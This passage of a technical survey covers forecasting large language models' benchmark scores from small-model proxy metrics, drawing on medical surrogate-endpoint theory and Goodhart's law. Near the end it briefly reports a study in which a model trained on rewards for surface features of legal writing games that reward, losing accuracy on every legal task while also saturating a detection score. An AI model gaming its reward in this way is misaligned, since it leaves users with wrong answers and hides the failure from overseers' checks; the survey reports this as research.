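| ARC-Challenge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the trace. Adding the weights reduced the average error on held-out points only from 1.46 to 1.38 percentage points. The trace helped most on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, where the reference answers are short, and less on GSM8K, which already includes step-by-step solutions.

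Almost everything improves over a training run, so any measure that moves steadily will track the large model's score. A high R² here is weak evidence that a measure can be used to choose between corpora. Koh and colleagues tested this more directly, but with only two corpora. They fitted the relation between a 1B model's rBridge loss and a 7B model's accuracy on one corpus, then applied it unchanged to the other. The predictions ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks, with errors below 1.5 points on four and 9.7 points on CommonsenseQA.

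### Eighty ways to compare a model with an expert

rBridge needs the stronger model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release and human experts can't supply. Patel and colleagues need only the text of a solution. At each token, they compute ten statistics from the small model's probabilities.

| Statistic | Value at one token |
|---|---|
| Loss | −log of the probability of the expert's token |
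| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 if the expert's token is among the model's k most likely tokens, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy | How spread out the model's probabilities are, from 0 to 1 |
| Rank | Place of the expert's token in the model's order of likelihood |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / rank |
| Margin | Highest probability minus that of the expert's token |
| Wrong-confidence | Highest probability, if it belongs to a token other than the expert's; otherwise 0 |

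They then average each statistic over the solution in eight ways. One treats all tokens alike. The others give more weight to tokens that the model finds likely or unlikely, to positions where its entropy is high or low, to tokens that are common or rare in the solutions, or to tokens whose loss is close to the solution's average. Ten statistics and eight weightings make 80 proxy metrics, each of the form

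Φ = s × Σ mₜwₜ / Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the statistic at token t, wₜ is its weight, and s is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher value means a better model. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a solution ends with the three tokens "Total", "=" and "42", with these values.

| Token | Small model's probability | Loss in bits | Rank | Stronger model's probability | rBridge weight | Share of all solution tokens |
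|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1% |
| = | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 42 | 1/16 | 4 | 7 | 0.90 | 1 | 1% |

The plain losses add up to 8 bits, and "42" contributes half of them. With rBridge's weights, the three losses become 0, 0.8 and 4 bits, so "42" contributes 83% of the total. The word "Total" no longer counts because the solution could have begun in many other ways.

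Top-5 accuracy is 1 for the first two tokens and 0 for "42", so the average is 0.67 if all tokens count equally. Weighting by frequency gives (1 × 1 + 1 × 8 + 0 × 1) / 10, or 0.90. A model that also ranked "42" among its top five would gain 0.33 on the unweighted average but only 0.10 on the weighted one. Frequency weighting gave the best results when Patel and colleagues ranked corpora, although it seems a strange choice for a reasoning task.

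### Three tests

The first test was to rank the 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered competition math (AIME and HMMT), graduate-level science (GPQA), competitive programming (USACO) and broad expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Three strong open models wrote the solutions. Patel and colleagues kept solutions with wrong answers because real experts also make mistakes. They used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

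No single measure worked well on every benchmark. Even the best one, chosen after seeing all the results, had an average rank correlation of only 0.62. Patel and colleagues therefore combined measures by fitting a linear formula to the scores of 60% of the models on four benchmarks. They used the formula to rank all 18 models on the other two benchmarks, and repeated the process for every possible pair.

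| Method | Average rank correlation on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single measure on the other four benchmarks | 0.54 |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to about 81% of pairs in the right order. That correlation depends on scores from several other benchmarks. When Patel and colleagues fitted the formula to just one benchmark, the correlation fell to between about 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used.

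The second test used the DataDecide corpora, models of 4 to 90 million parameters, and solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B. Frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy gave a decision accuracy of over 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by the small models' own accuracy required over a tenth of the target's compute to do as well, roughly 10,000 times as much.

Patel and colleagues tried all 80 measures and reported the one that best matched the 1B models' ranking, but a developer choosing a corpus wouldn't know that ranking. The best of 80 measures will also match the ranking somewhat better here than it would on new corpora. The target was average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, so the test doesn't show that worked solutions can rank corpora for GSM8K or Minerva MATH, where the probability of the reference answer had failed to do so.

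The third test used one training run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points with a worked-solution proxy, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute alone. The worked-solution proxy was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its error on HellaSwag was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss. But on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its error was 6.9 points, while compute alone predicted accuracy almost exactly.

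The curves for loss and for the proxy start from the value measured at the final checkpoint. A developer making a real forecast wouldn't have that value and would have to extrapolate it too. Patel and colleagues tested this extrapolation separately on the six reasoning benchmarks, over about a fourfold increase in compute, and the average error was 3% of the proxy's range. They did not combine the two steps to forecast accuracy on a hard reasoning task.

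### Models that almost never succeed

Van Adrichem and colleagues got much worse results from loss on worked solutions. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which gives models part of the solution as a hint, and ranked seven models on AIME and seven on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. The models' true accuracies ranged from 0.06% to 0.81% on AIME and from 1.7% to 3.0% on HLE. They established the correct order by having each model attempt every AIME problem 4,096 times and every HLE problem 1,024 times.

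They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Ranking the seven models by loss gave a tau of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. That ranking ordered 14 of the 21 pairs of models correctly on AIME and 10 on HLE, while a random ordering would average 10.5. On AIME, two attempts per problem were enough to rank the models as well as loss did.

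These results conflict with those of Patel and colleagues less than it appears from the headline figures. Van Adrichem and colleagues used plain loss, and Patel and colleagues also found that plain loss on expert solutions ranks models poorly. On MMLU-Pro, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.27, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.18. The 0.81 came from a formula that combines 80 measures and learns from other benchmarks. Neither study tried that formula on models whose scores were nearly equal and close to zero.

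How well a proxy works also depends on which models are compared. rBridge did well when Koh and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different corpora, but poorly when Patel and colleagues compared models from different families. Families differ in writing style and post-training, and both can change the probability a model assigns to someone else's solution without changing how many problems it can solve. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw a related problem in post-trained families, where bits-per-byte on solutions followed model size much less closely than on the Delphi ladder.

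The order of models that score near zero may also be a poor guide to their ability. In the HLE set, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scores 2.6%, above the 32-billion-parameter version at 2.4%. A proxy that ranks the larger model first scores lower for it, although few developers would call that ranking a mistake. The order also depends on how many attempts each model gets. With five attempts, ranking the HLE models by pass@k agreed fairly well with ranking them by average accuracy (a tau of 0.62), but with fifty attempts the two rankings hardly agreed at all (0.05).

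Developers can therefore reasonably use loss on worked solutions to compare corpora under a fixed recipe. To compare models of different origins, they need a proxy fitted to benchmark scores.

### Learning which tokens matter

A forecaster can also learn the weights from models whose scores are already known, instead of choosing them by a rule. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) used a small language model with one trainable layer to assign a weight to every token in 550 sample texts from several benchmarks. They alternated between fitting an S-shaped curve from the weighted loss to benchmark accuracy and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. The weights learned for a set of reasoning tasks were largest on tokens that a model can predict only by drawing on earlier context.

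They fitted the weights and the curve on smaller open models and predicted the scores of larger ones, such as Llama-3-70B. The typical error on MMLU was 3.8 points, compared with 15 for unweighted loss on the same texts and 18 for loss on the right answer. On GSM8K it was 8 points, compared with 27 and 31. Unweighted loss predicted HellaSwag scores slightly better, perhaps because its questions about everyday situations require much the same skill as predicting ordinary text.

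These methods differ in how much a forecaster must already know.

| Proxy | Text required | Benchmark scores required |
|---|---|---|
| rBridge | Reasoning traces, with the stronger model's token probabilities | None for ranking; large-model scores from one corpus for predicting accuracy |
| One of the 80 measures | Worked solutions | Enough to choose the measure |
| All 80 combined | Worked solutions | Several models' scores on other benchmarks |
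| Capability salience vector | A few hundred sample texts | Many models' scores on the target benchmark |

The last method doesn't work for a new benchmark or one where every existing model scores near zero, because it would have no scores to learn the weights from.

### Other benchmarks as the proxy

A forecaster can also use benchmark scores directly, without token probabilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. GSM8K had the largest weight in the first component (0.55), and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models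 repeat common falsehoods, had the smallest (0.08).

Let S be a model's position on these components and C its training compute. Within a family f,

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

and for a target metric E, scaled from 0 to 1,

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

where σ is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to the family, while β and α are the same for all families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in the older OPT family. A scaling law based on compute needs a separate fit for each family. The second equation can use all the families at once, and it works even for a model whose compute is secret.

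Ruan and colleagues used it to forecast how well models act as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools. They predicted GPT-4's agent scores with high precision from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and the models' programming ability contributed most to the prediction.

In their first test, Patel and colleagues fitted their formula to scores on four hard benchmarks but compared it only with methods that don't use those scores. Because one component dominates, ranking models by their average on the four could also predict their ranking on the other two well. Unlike that average, the formula can rank a model that nobody has run on any benchmark.

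### Forecasting agents from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, applied the same approach to the best models available at a given date. They considered two possible middle steps, the first principal component and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. They fitted a straight line from compute or release date to the middle step and an S-shaped curve from there to the benchmark score. They tested each route on 38 models by fitting it to earlier ones and predicting later ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for the leading models.

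| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The middle step helped whenever the forecast started from the release date. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because there were so few leading models and some test periods were as short as two months. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo, because companies no longer publish the compute of their best models and nearly all of those models have Elo ratings. Forecasts from release dates are useful to a safety team that wants to know when to expect a capability, but not to a developer comparing two training recipes, since both models would have the same date.

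The main target was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real bugs in software projects. An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort people put into the prompts, tools and surrounding software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' simple agent and 62% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. (Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.) They expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and the low-elicitation score to reach it in January 2028.

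Pimpale and colleagues warned that both forecasts might be too low, because the data behind them came almost entirely from models that predate training to reason at length. We can use a public leaderboard to score only the high-elicitation forecast. Scoring the low-elicitation forecast requires running the models available in January 2026 with the agent it assumes, which has a shell, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. A leaderboard score well above 54% wouldn't show that the low-elicitation forecast was too low, since the gap could come from a better agent as easily as from a better model.

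## Conditions under which a proxy may stand in for the target

Medical researchers have argued for decades about when one measurement may replace another. A trial that measures survival can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size. They call this a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint. These correspond to the proxy metric and the target metric in AI forecasting, where the theory is much less developed.

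### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition that most later work starts from. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists four requirements, where T is the true endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment:

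1. The treatment affects T.
2. The treatment affects S.
3. T depends on S.
4. Among patients with the same S, T does not depend on the treatment.

The fourth requirement does most of the work. In symbols,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For blood pressure to be a valid surrogate for strokes, a treated patient with a pressure of 130 must have the same stroke risk as an untreated patient with the same pressure. A drug that lowers blood pressure but damages the arteries would violate this condition, and a trial that measured only blood pressure would not detect the damage.

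*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to check because, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out, something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose frail patients have higher blood pressure and more strokes, and that a treated and an untreated patient both measure 130. Without the drug, the treated patient's blood pressure might have been 150, so that patient is probably frailer. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of frailty.

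### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the patient with frequent extra heartbeats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the reasoning that drugs that suppress the extra beats should therefore save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing in 1987 whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the main figures. The trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had recently had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Of these, 755 took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as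 likely to die (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia (1.7 to 7.9).

According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but also caused deadly arrhythmias. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, with more deaths among treated patients. The surrogate failed Prentice's fourth requirement because a treated patient with few extra beats was in more danger than an untreated patient with equally few.

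A treatment can make patients worse off even though it improves a surrogate and patients with better surrogate values do better. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result too broadly, to kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. A surrogate can predict outcomes for one treatment but not another, so its success or failure in one trial is weak evidence about other treatments or patients.

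### Correlation across patients and across trials

Patients with more extra heartbeats die more often, but this is a correlation across patients. To choose between treatments, researchers need a correlation across trials, with each trial providing the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint. If the treatments that improved the surrogate most also saved the most lives, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate gives some indication of its effect on survival.

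*Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* lists this meta-analytic approach and Prentice's criteria as the two classical methods. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

For a model developer, the "patients" are models of different sizes, or checkpoints from one training run. A "trial" is a comparison between two options, such as two corpora, at the same model size. The invented scores below show how much the two correlations can differ.

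| Model size | Corpus A, bits-per-byte | Corpus A, accuracy | Corpus B, bits-per-byte | Corpus B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 1.00 | 40% | 0.95 | 38% |
| 300M | 0.90 | 46% | 0.85 | 44% |
| 1B | 0.80 | 52% | 0.75 | 50% |

Within each corpus, bits-per-byte predicts accuracy perfectly, and across all six models the correlation is still strong, at −0.88. But at every size, corpus B has better bits-per-byte and worse accuracy, so a developer who used bits-per-byte to choose a corpus would always choose the wrong one.

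The relevant correlation is therefore between differences in the proxy and differences in the target. The developer compares pairs of options at the same model size and counts how often the two differences have the same sign. Ten separate pairs are enough for a rough test, since a useless proxy would match the target's sign in eight or more of them only about 5% of the time.

### The proxy must add information

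A proxy is worth measuring only if it provides information about the small models that their target scores don't. Some reasonable-looking proxies don't meet this condition.

Van Adrichem and colleagues use a deliberately bad example, which they call answer mixing. With probability H, the test hands the model the correct answer, and otherwise the model answers on its own. Accuracy on the easier test is then

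Acc(M, H) = H + (1 − H) × Acc(M, 0)

where Acc(M, 0) is model M's accuracy on the original test. With H at 0.5, a model that scored 10% now scores 55%, and a model that scored zero now scores 50%. Every model is off the floor. But all the models that scored zero before now score exactly 50%, so the forecaster still can't tell them apart.

Their Proposition 1 generalizes the example. Suppose that a model's score on the easier test depends only on H and on its original score, so that one fixed formula g converts the original score into the easier one:

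Acc(M, H) = g(H, Acc(M, 0))

Then the easier scores cannot improve the best possible forecast. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any forecasting rule that uses the small models' original scores and their easier scores.
2. Build a second rule that starts from the original scores alone, calculates the easier scores with g, and feeds everything into the first rule.
3. Both rules receive the same numbers in the end, so they make the same forecast for every possible series of models. Their errors are the same too, on average and in the worst case. The easier scores therefore gave the first rule no advantage.
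4. The easier scores can't hurt the best forecast either, because a forecaster is free to ignore them.

If every small model scores zero, the original scores leave the large model's accuracy wide open, and so do the easier ones.

The second measurement in the proof doesn't have to be an accuracy. It can be any proxy that a forecaster could calculate from the target score, such as its logarithm or rank. The proof doesn't apply to bits-per-byte, because two models that both score zero on GSM8K can assign very different probabilities to the correct solutions. It also doesn't apply to a test that reveals part of a worked solution, because some models that score zero can use the hint and others can't.

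The proposition assumes that scores are exact. In practice, two models with true accuracies of 0.1% and 0.3% may both score zero on 200 problems. Answer mixing makes the difference even harder to detect. At an H of 0.5, the gap halves to 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error of the better model's score grows from about 0.4 percentage points to 3.5.

A proxy can contain new information that is irrelevant to the target. To test for this, a developer can take several recipes whose small models all score at the floor on the target, rank them by the proxy, and train each recipe at a size where the target scores differ. If the proxy's ranking predicts the order of those scores no better than chance, its extra information is irrelevant to the target. On the DataDecide corpora, the probability of a correct program passed a test of this kind, but the probability of a correct math solution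 failed.

A proxy that carries relevant information about the target may still be good enough only to rank models, not to predict their scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to forecast GSM8K accuracy from bits-per-byte using only the smaller Delphi models. Bits-per-byte improved as these models got larger, but their accuracies were all near zero, so the data showed no rise in accuracy to fit. The fitted curve predicted roughly zero accuracy for the largest model, which was 16 to 24 points too low.

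### The link must hold across the options compared

Prentice's fourth requirement carries over directly. If two models have the same proxy score, their expected target scores should be the same whichever option produced them:

E(target | proxy, option) = E(target | proxy)

The results from every option should fall on one curve when the target is plotted against the proxy. The two corpora in the table above have separate curves, five points of accuracy apart.

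For multiple-choice benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues traced much of the difficulty of predicting accuracy to how probability is spread over the wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question, it is correct when the other 0.6 is spread evenly, because each wrong answer has only 0.2, but incorrect when the 0.6 all goes to one wrong answer. The probability of the right answer therefore doesn't determine by itself whether the model is correct.

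The proxy and accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, a change of training data might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of the most likely wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. The proxy rises, but accuracy falls because the wrong answer is now more likely than the right one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
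| Probability of the most likely wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the other two answers together | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the right answer, in bits | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| Right answer's share of the listed options | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Margin over the most likely wrong answer | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

Correct probability rises by half and loss falls by a quarter, but the model now gets the question wrong.

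Such cases need not cancel out over a large benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that accuracy depends on which answer is ahead on each question, which cannot be seen from averages. For example, the right answer might have a probability of 0.30 on each of two questions. If the strongest wrong answer has 0.20 on both, the model gets both right. If it has 0.05 on one and 0.35 on the other, the average is still 0.20 but accuracy is 50%. A forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers on each question.

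It is difficult to predict how much probability a model will give to the wrong answers. Across the five model families that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, right and wrong answers usually both gained probability as compute grew. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Using a smoother score didn't help if the score still depended on the wrong answers. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, tracked compute about as poorly as the right answer's share of the probability across the available choices.

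Correct probability can still serve as a proxy if the probabilities of the wrong answers respond in much the same way to every corpus under comparison, because they then add noise without favoring one corpus over another. It can mislead when a corpus moves them differently, for example by repeating a popular misconception. An answer with more than half of the listed options' total probability must rank first. Small models seldom assign that much to one answer, so the proxy becomes more reliable as models improve.

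A developer can test the link at any size where accuracy is above chance by drawing the graph with a separate curve for each option. The proxy passes if the gaps between the curves are no larger than the noise across seeds. On multiple-choice tasks, the developer should also track the margin and distrust any option that improves the probability of the correct answer but worsens the margin.

### When equal loss means equal performance

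Researchers have tested this condition most often for loss on ordinary text, and their results seem to conflict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had run. Only 18 of them (39%) showed performance improving smoothly along the expected curve as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

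The 39% figure applies to one set of models and is not the chance that a new benchmark will be predictable. Many of the 46 tasks were too hard for those models. A trend can also be missed when the models are too similar. BoolQ scores showed no trend among the DataDecide models, whose losses covered a narrow range, but did among Gadre and colleagues' models, whose losses covered a wider one.

In the same study, Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could change which training corpus looked better. This result matters more for choosing data, since developers need a common text on which to compare models trained on different corpora. The study compared C4, a collection of web pages, with RedPajama, a broader mixture.

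| Benchmark | Text used to measure loss | Corpus with better scores at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | C4 | No difference |
| HellaSwag | Code in 100 programming languages | C4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | C4 | RedPajama |
| CoQA | Code in 100 programming languages | C4 |

The likely reason is that C4 contains very little code. A model trained on it has to be strong in general to match the code loss of a model trained on more code. When the two have equal loss on code, the C4 model is therefore better at nearly everything else.

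Qin and colleagues got a much tidier result from their runs on repeated and paraphrased text. They plotted two measures against bits-per-byte on held-out documents: mean accuracy on five benchmarks, and average bits-per-byte on the correct answers to harder ones. For each measure, all the runs fell on a single curve. At a given held-out loss, how the developers had repeated or paraphrased the text made no visible difference to benchmark results, which meets Prentice's fourth requirement about as well as one could hope.

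Every run drew on one corpus, Dolma 3, and the paraphrases restated documents from that corpus, so the models were trained on text about the same subjects. The curve also covers such a wide range of sizes that a gap of one or two points between strategies could be hard to see, though a gap of that size can determine which strategy to choose.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) helps to reconcile the two results. In its experiments, the training data determined how a model's loss on one text related to its loss on another text or on a benchmark. Model size, tokenizer, optimization settings and even switching from a transformer to a quite different architecture had little effect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on this finding in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They use small models to compare architectures, holding the data fixed and assuming that equal loss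 then means equal capability. They expect research that compares data to need other techniques.

A developer choosing between two designs with close losses can't rely on loss alone. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 wide layers to one with 256 narrow layers. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but scored slightly worse on benchmarks.

A proxy can also track the target across large differences but not small ones. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every method of altering the training text raised mean accuracy above the baseline's 41.0%, as expected from their lower losses. But loss only weakly predicted how the methods ranked against each other, because a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy at 150 million parameters.

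### Targets measured after further training

In an older study, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) separated loss from performance more sharply. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text themselves, they knew the lowest possible loss and could train several models almost down to it. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations (the numbers the model computes while making a prediction) and measured the classifier's accuracy on two tasks.

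| How the model was made | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| A lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst results on both tasks, because its representations are only its predictions and have none of the grammatical structure that the classifier needed.

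The mechanism is general, even though two of these three models were built to illustrate a point and real models on real text don't come close to the lowest possible loss. Loss measures a model's outputs, but the results of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a particular task) also depend on the model's internals.

Modern language models show the same effect without deliberate spoiling. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. They recorded which value gave the lowest loss after pretraining and which gave the best average results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

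| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a developer who minimized pretraining loss would have picked a model that was worse after fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that optimization settings matter little, because they looked at models before any fine-tuning.

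Longer training can cause a similar problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining can make a model adapt less well, especially when the new task is unlike the pretraining text. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports the same problem in a model of brain signals, whose loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 late in training while its average score after fine-tuning fell from 59.1% to 57.1%.

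Loss remains useful during fine-tuning if the runs being compared are similar enough. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs that shared a model, a dataset and a recipe. Runs with lower loss on held-out examples tended to get better grades on customer tasks, and the rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. At −0.38, loss would order only about 60% of pairs of runs correctly.

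Most of the apparent conflict comes down to what differed between the runs and when the researchers measured the target.

| Source | What differed between runs | When researchers measured the target | Did equal loss mean equal results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Repetition or paraphrase of one corpus; model size | After pretraining | Yes, on average over benchmarks |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Size, settings, tokenizer, architecture | After pretraining | Nearly |
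| *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* | Depth and width | During or after pretraining | Not for close comparisons |
| Lourie and colleagues | Training corpus | After pretraining | No, and the answer changed with the text used to measure loss |
| Liu and colleagues | Training method, length and model size | After training on the new task | No |
| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | After fine-tuning | No |

Loss is most reliable as a proxy when all the options being compared use the same training text and the developer will report the base model's average score. A developer choosing a corpus needs a proxy closer to the benchmark. If the published score will come from a fine-tuned model, the developer should fine-tune the small models before measuring them.

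### The link must hold across scale

A forecaster measures the relationship between proxy and target on small models and assumes it holds for a large one. Liu and colleagues found that this relationship can change with model size. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones, depending on the kind of text. Qin and colleagues saw no such change in their averages across models of 14 to 600 million parameters. What a proxy measures can also change with size. This seems to happen with the probability of the right answer on multiple-choice tasks.

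A more efficient training recipe reaches any given loss with a smaller model or fewer tokens. If model size improves the target independently of loss, the more efficient recipe will look worse at equal loss even when it is better at equal size. Developers should therefore compare recipes at both equal loss and equal compute, and give more weight to the comparison at equal compute, because they have to choose a recipe for a given compute budget.

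To test whether the link between proxy and target holds across scale, a developer can leave the largest one or two models out of the fit, predict their target scores from their measured proxy scores, and check the errors. Predictions that are all too high or all too low suggest that the curve is bending. Using measured proxy scores keeps errors in predicting the proxy out of the test.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves from loss to accuracy on models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then used them to predict the accuracy of new models from their true loss. The errors were about four times as large on other model families, of up to 12 billion parameters, as on new seeds of familiar runs. A good fit on one's own models is therefore weak evidence that the curve will hold for someone else's. Data, architecture and size all changed at once,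 so the result doesn't show which of them caused the larger errors.

### The link must survive optimization

Developers usually search for the option that scores best on a proxy, and this search can weaken the relationship between proxy and target that justified using the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it.

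To see how, write the proxy as the target plus an error:

proxy = target + error

An option can rank first on the proxy because its target value is high or because its proxy error is high. Suppose that 1,000 data mixtures have target values with a standard deviation of 1 and independent proxy errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, both normally distributed. The correlation between proxy and target is then 0.89. The mixture with the highest proxy score will be about 3.6 above average on the proxy and about 2.9 above average on the target, so choosing by the proxy exaggerates the gain but still finds a very good mixture.

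We now replace one of the mixtures with one full of text in the style of the benchmark's reference solutions. It scores 6 on the proxy, but its target value is −2. The correlation over all 1,000 mixtures falls only from 0.89 to 0.87, but the search now picks this mixture, which is worse than almost all the others.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimizing a proxy generally stays useful when extreme values of the target are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm. The correlation between proxy and target across ordinary options is weak evidence of whether optimization will help, because optimization selects extreme options. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers should validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use.

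The pressure that separates a proxy from its target is strongest when a model trains directly on the proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies a model trained with rewards for surface features of legal writing. Its accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks, reaching zero on nine. The paper also examines a separate score designed to detect this kind of failure. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 over both correct and incorrect answers. Afterward, nearly every answer scored about 0.99, and almost all of them were wrong. The score relied on some of the same surface features as the reward, so training on the reward made it unreliable too.

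Choosing a corpus by a proxy puts much less optimization pressure on the proxy than training a model on it would. But the pressure grows with the number of options, so an extreme error in the proxy is more likely to decide the outcome of a search over thousands of mixtures, like the one behind Olmo 3, than a choice between two corpora.

A developer can test for the problem by training the candidate ranked first by the proxy and one ranked near the middle, at a size where the target is measurable. If the first beats the second by much less than the proxy predicted, the search has probably selected for errors in the proxy. The comparison has to use the target itself, or a measure that shares as little as possible with the proxy. Bits-per-byte on a second set of reference solutions in the same style would not expose the mixture in the example.

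### A checklist

When a proxy passes a test, the result applies only to the kind of option tested. For example, a proxy that has ranked training corpora well still needs to be tested on architectures before a developer uses it to choose one.

| Question | Reject or replace the proxy if |
|---|---|
| Could someone calculate the proxy from the target score? | Yes |
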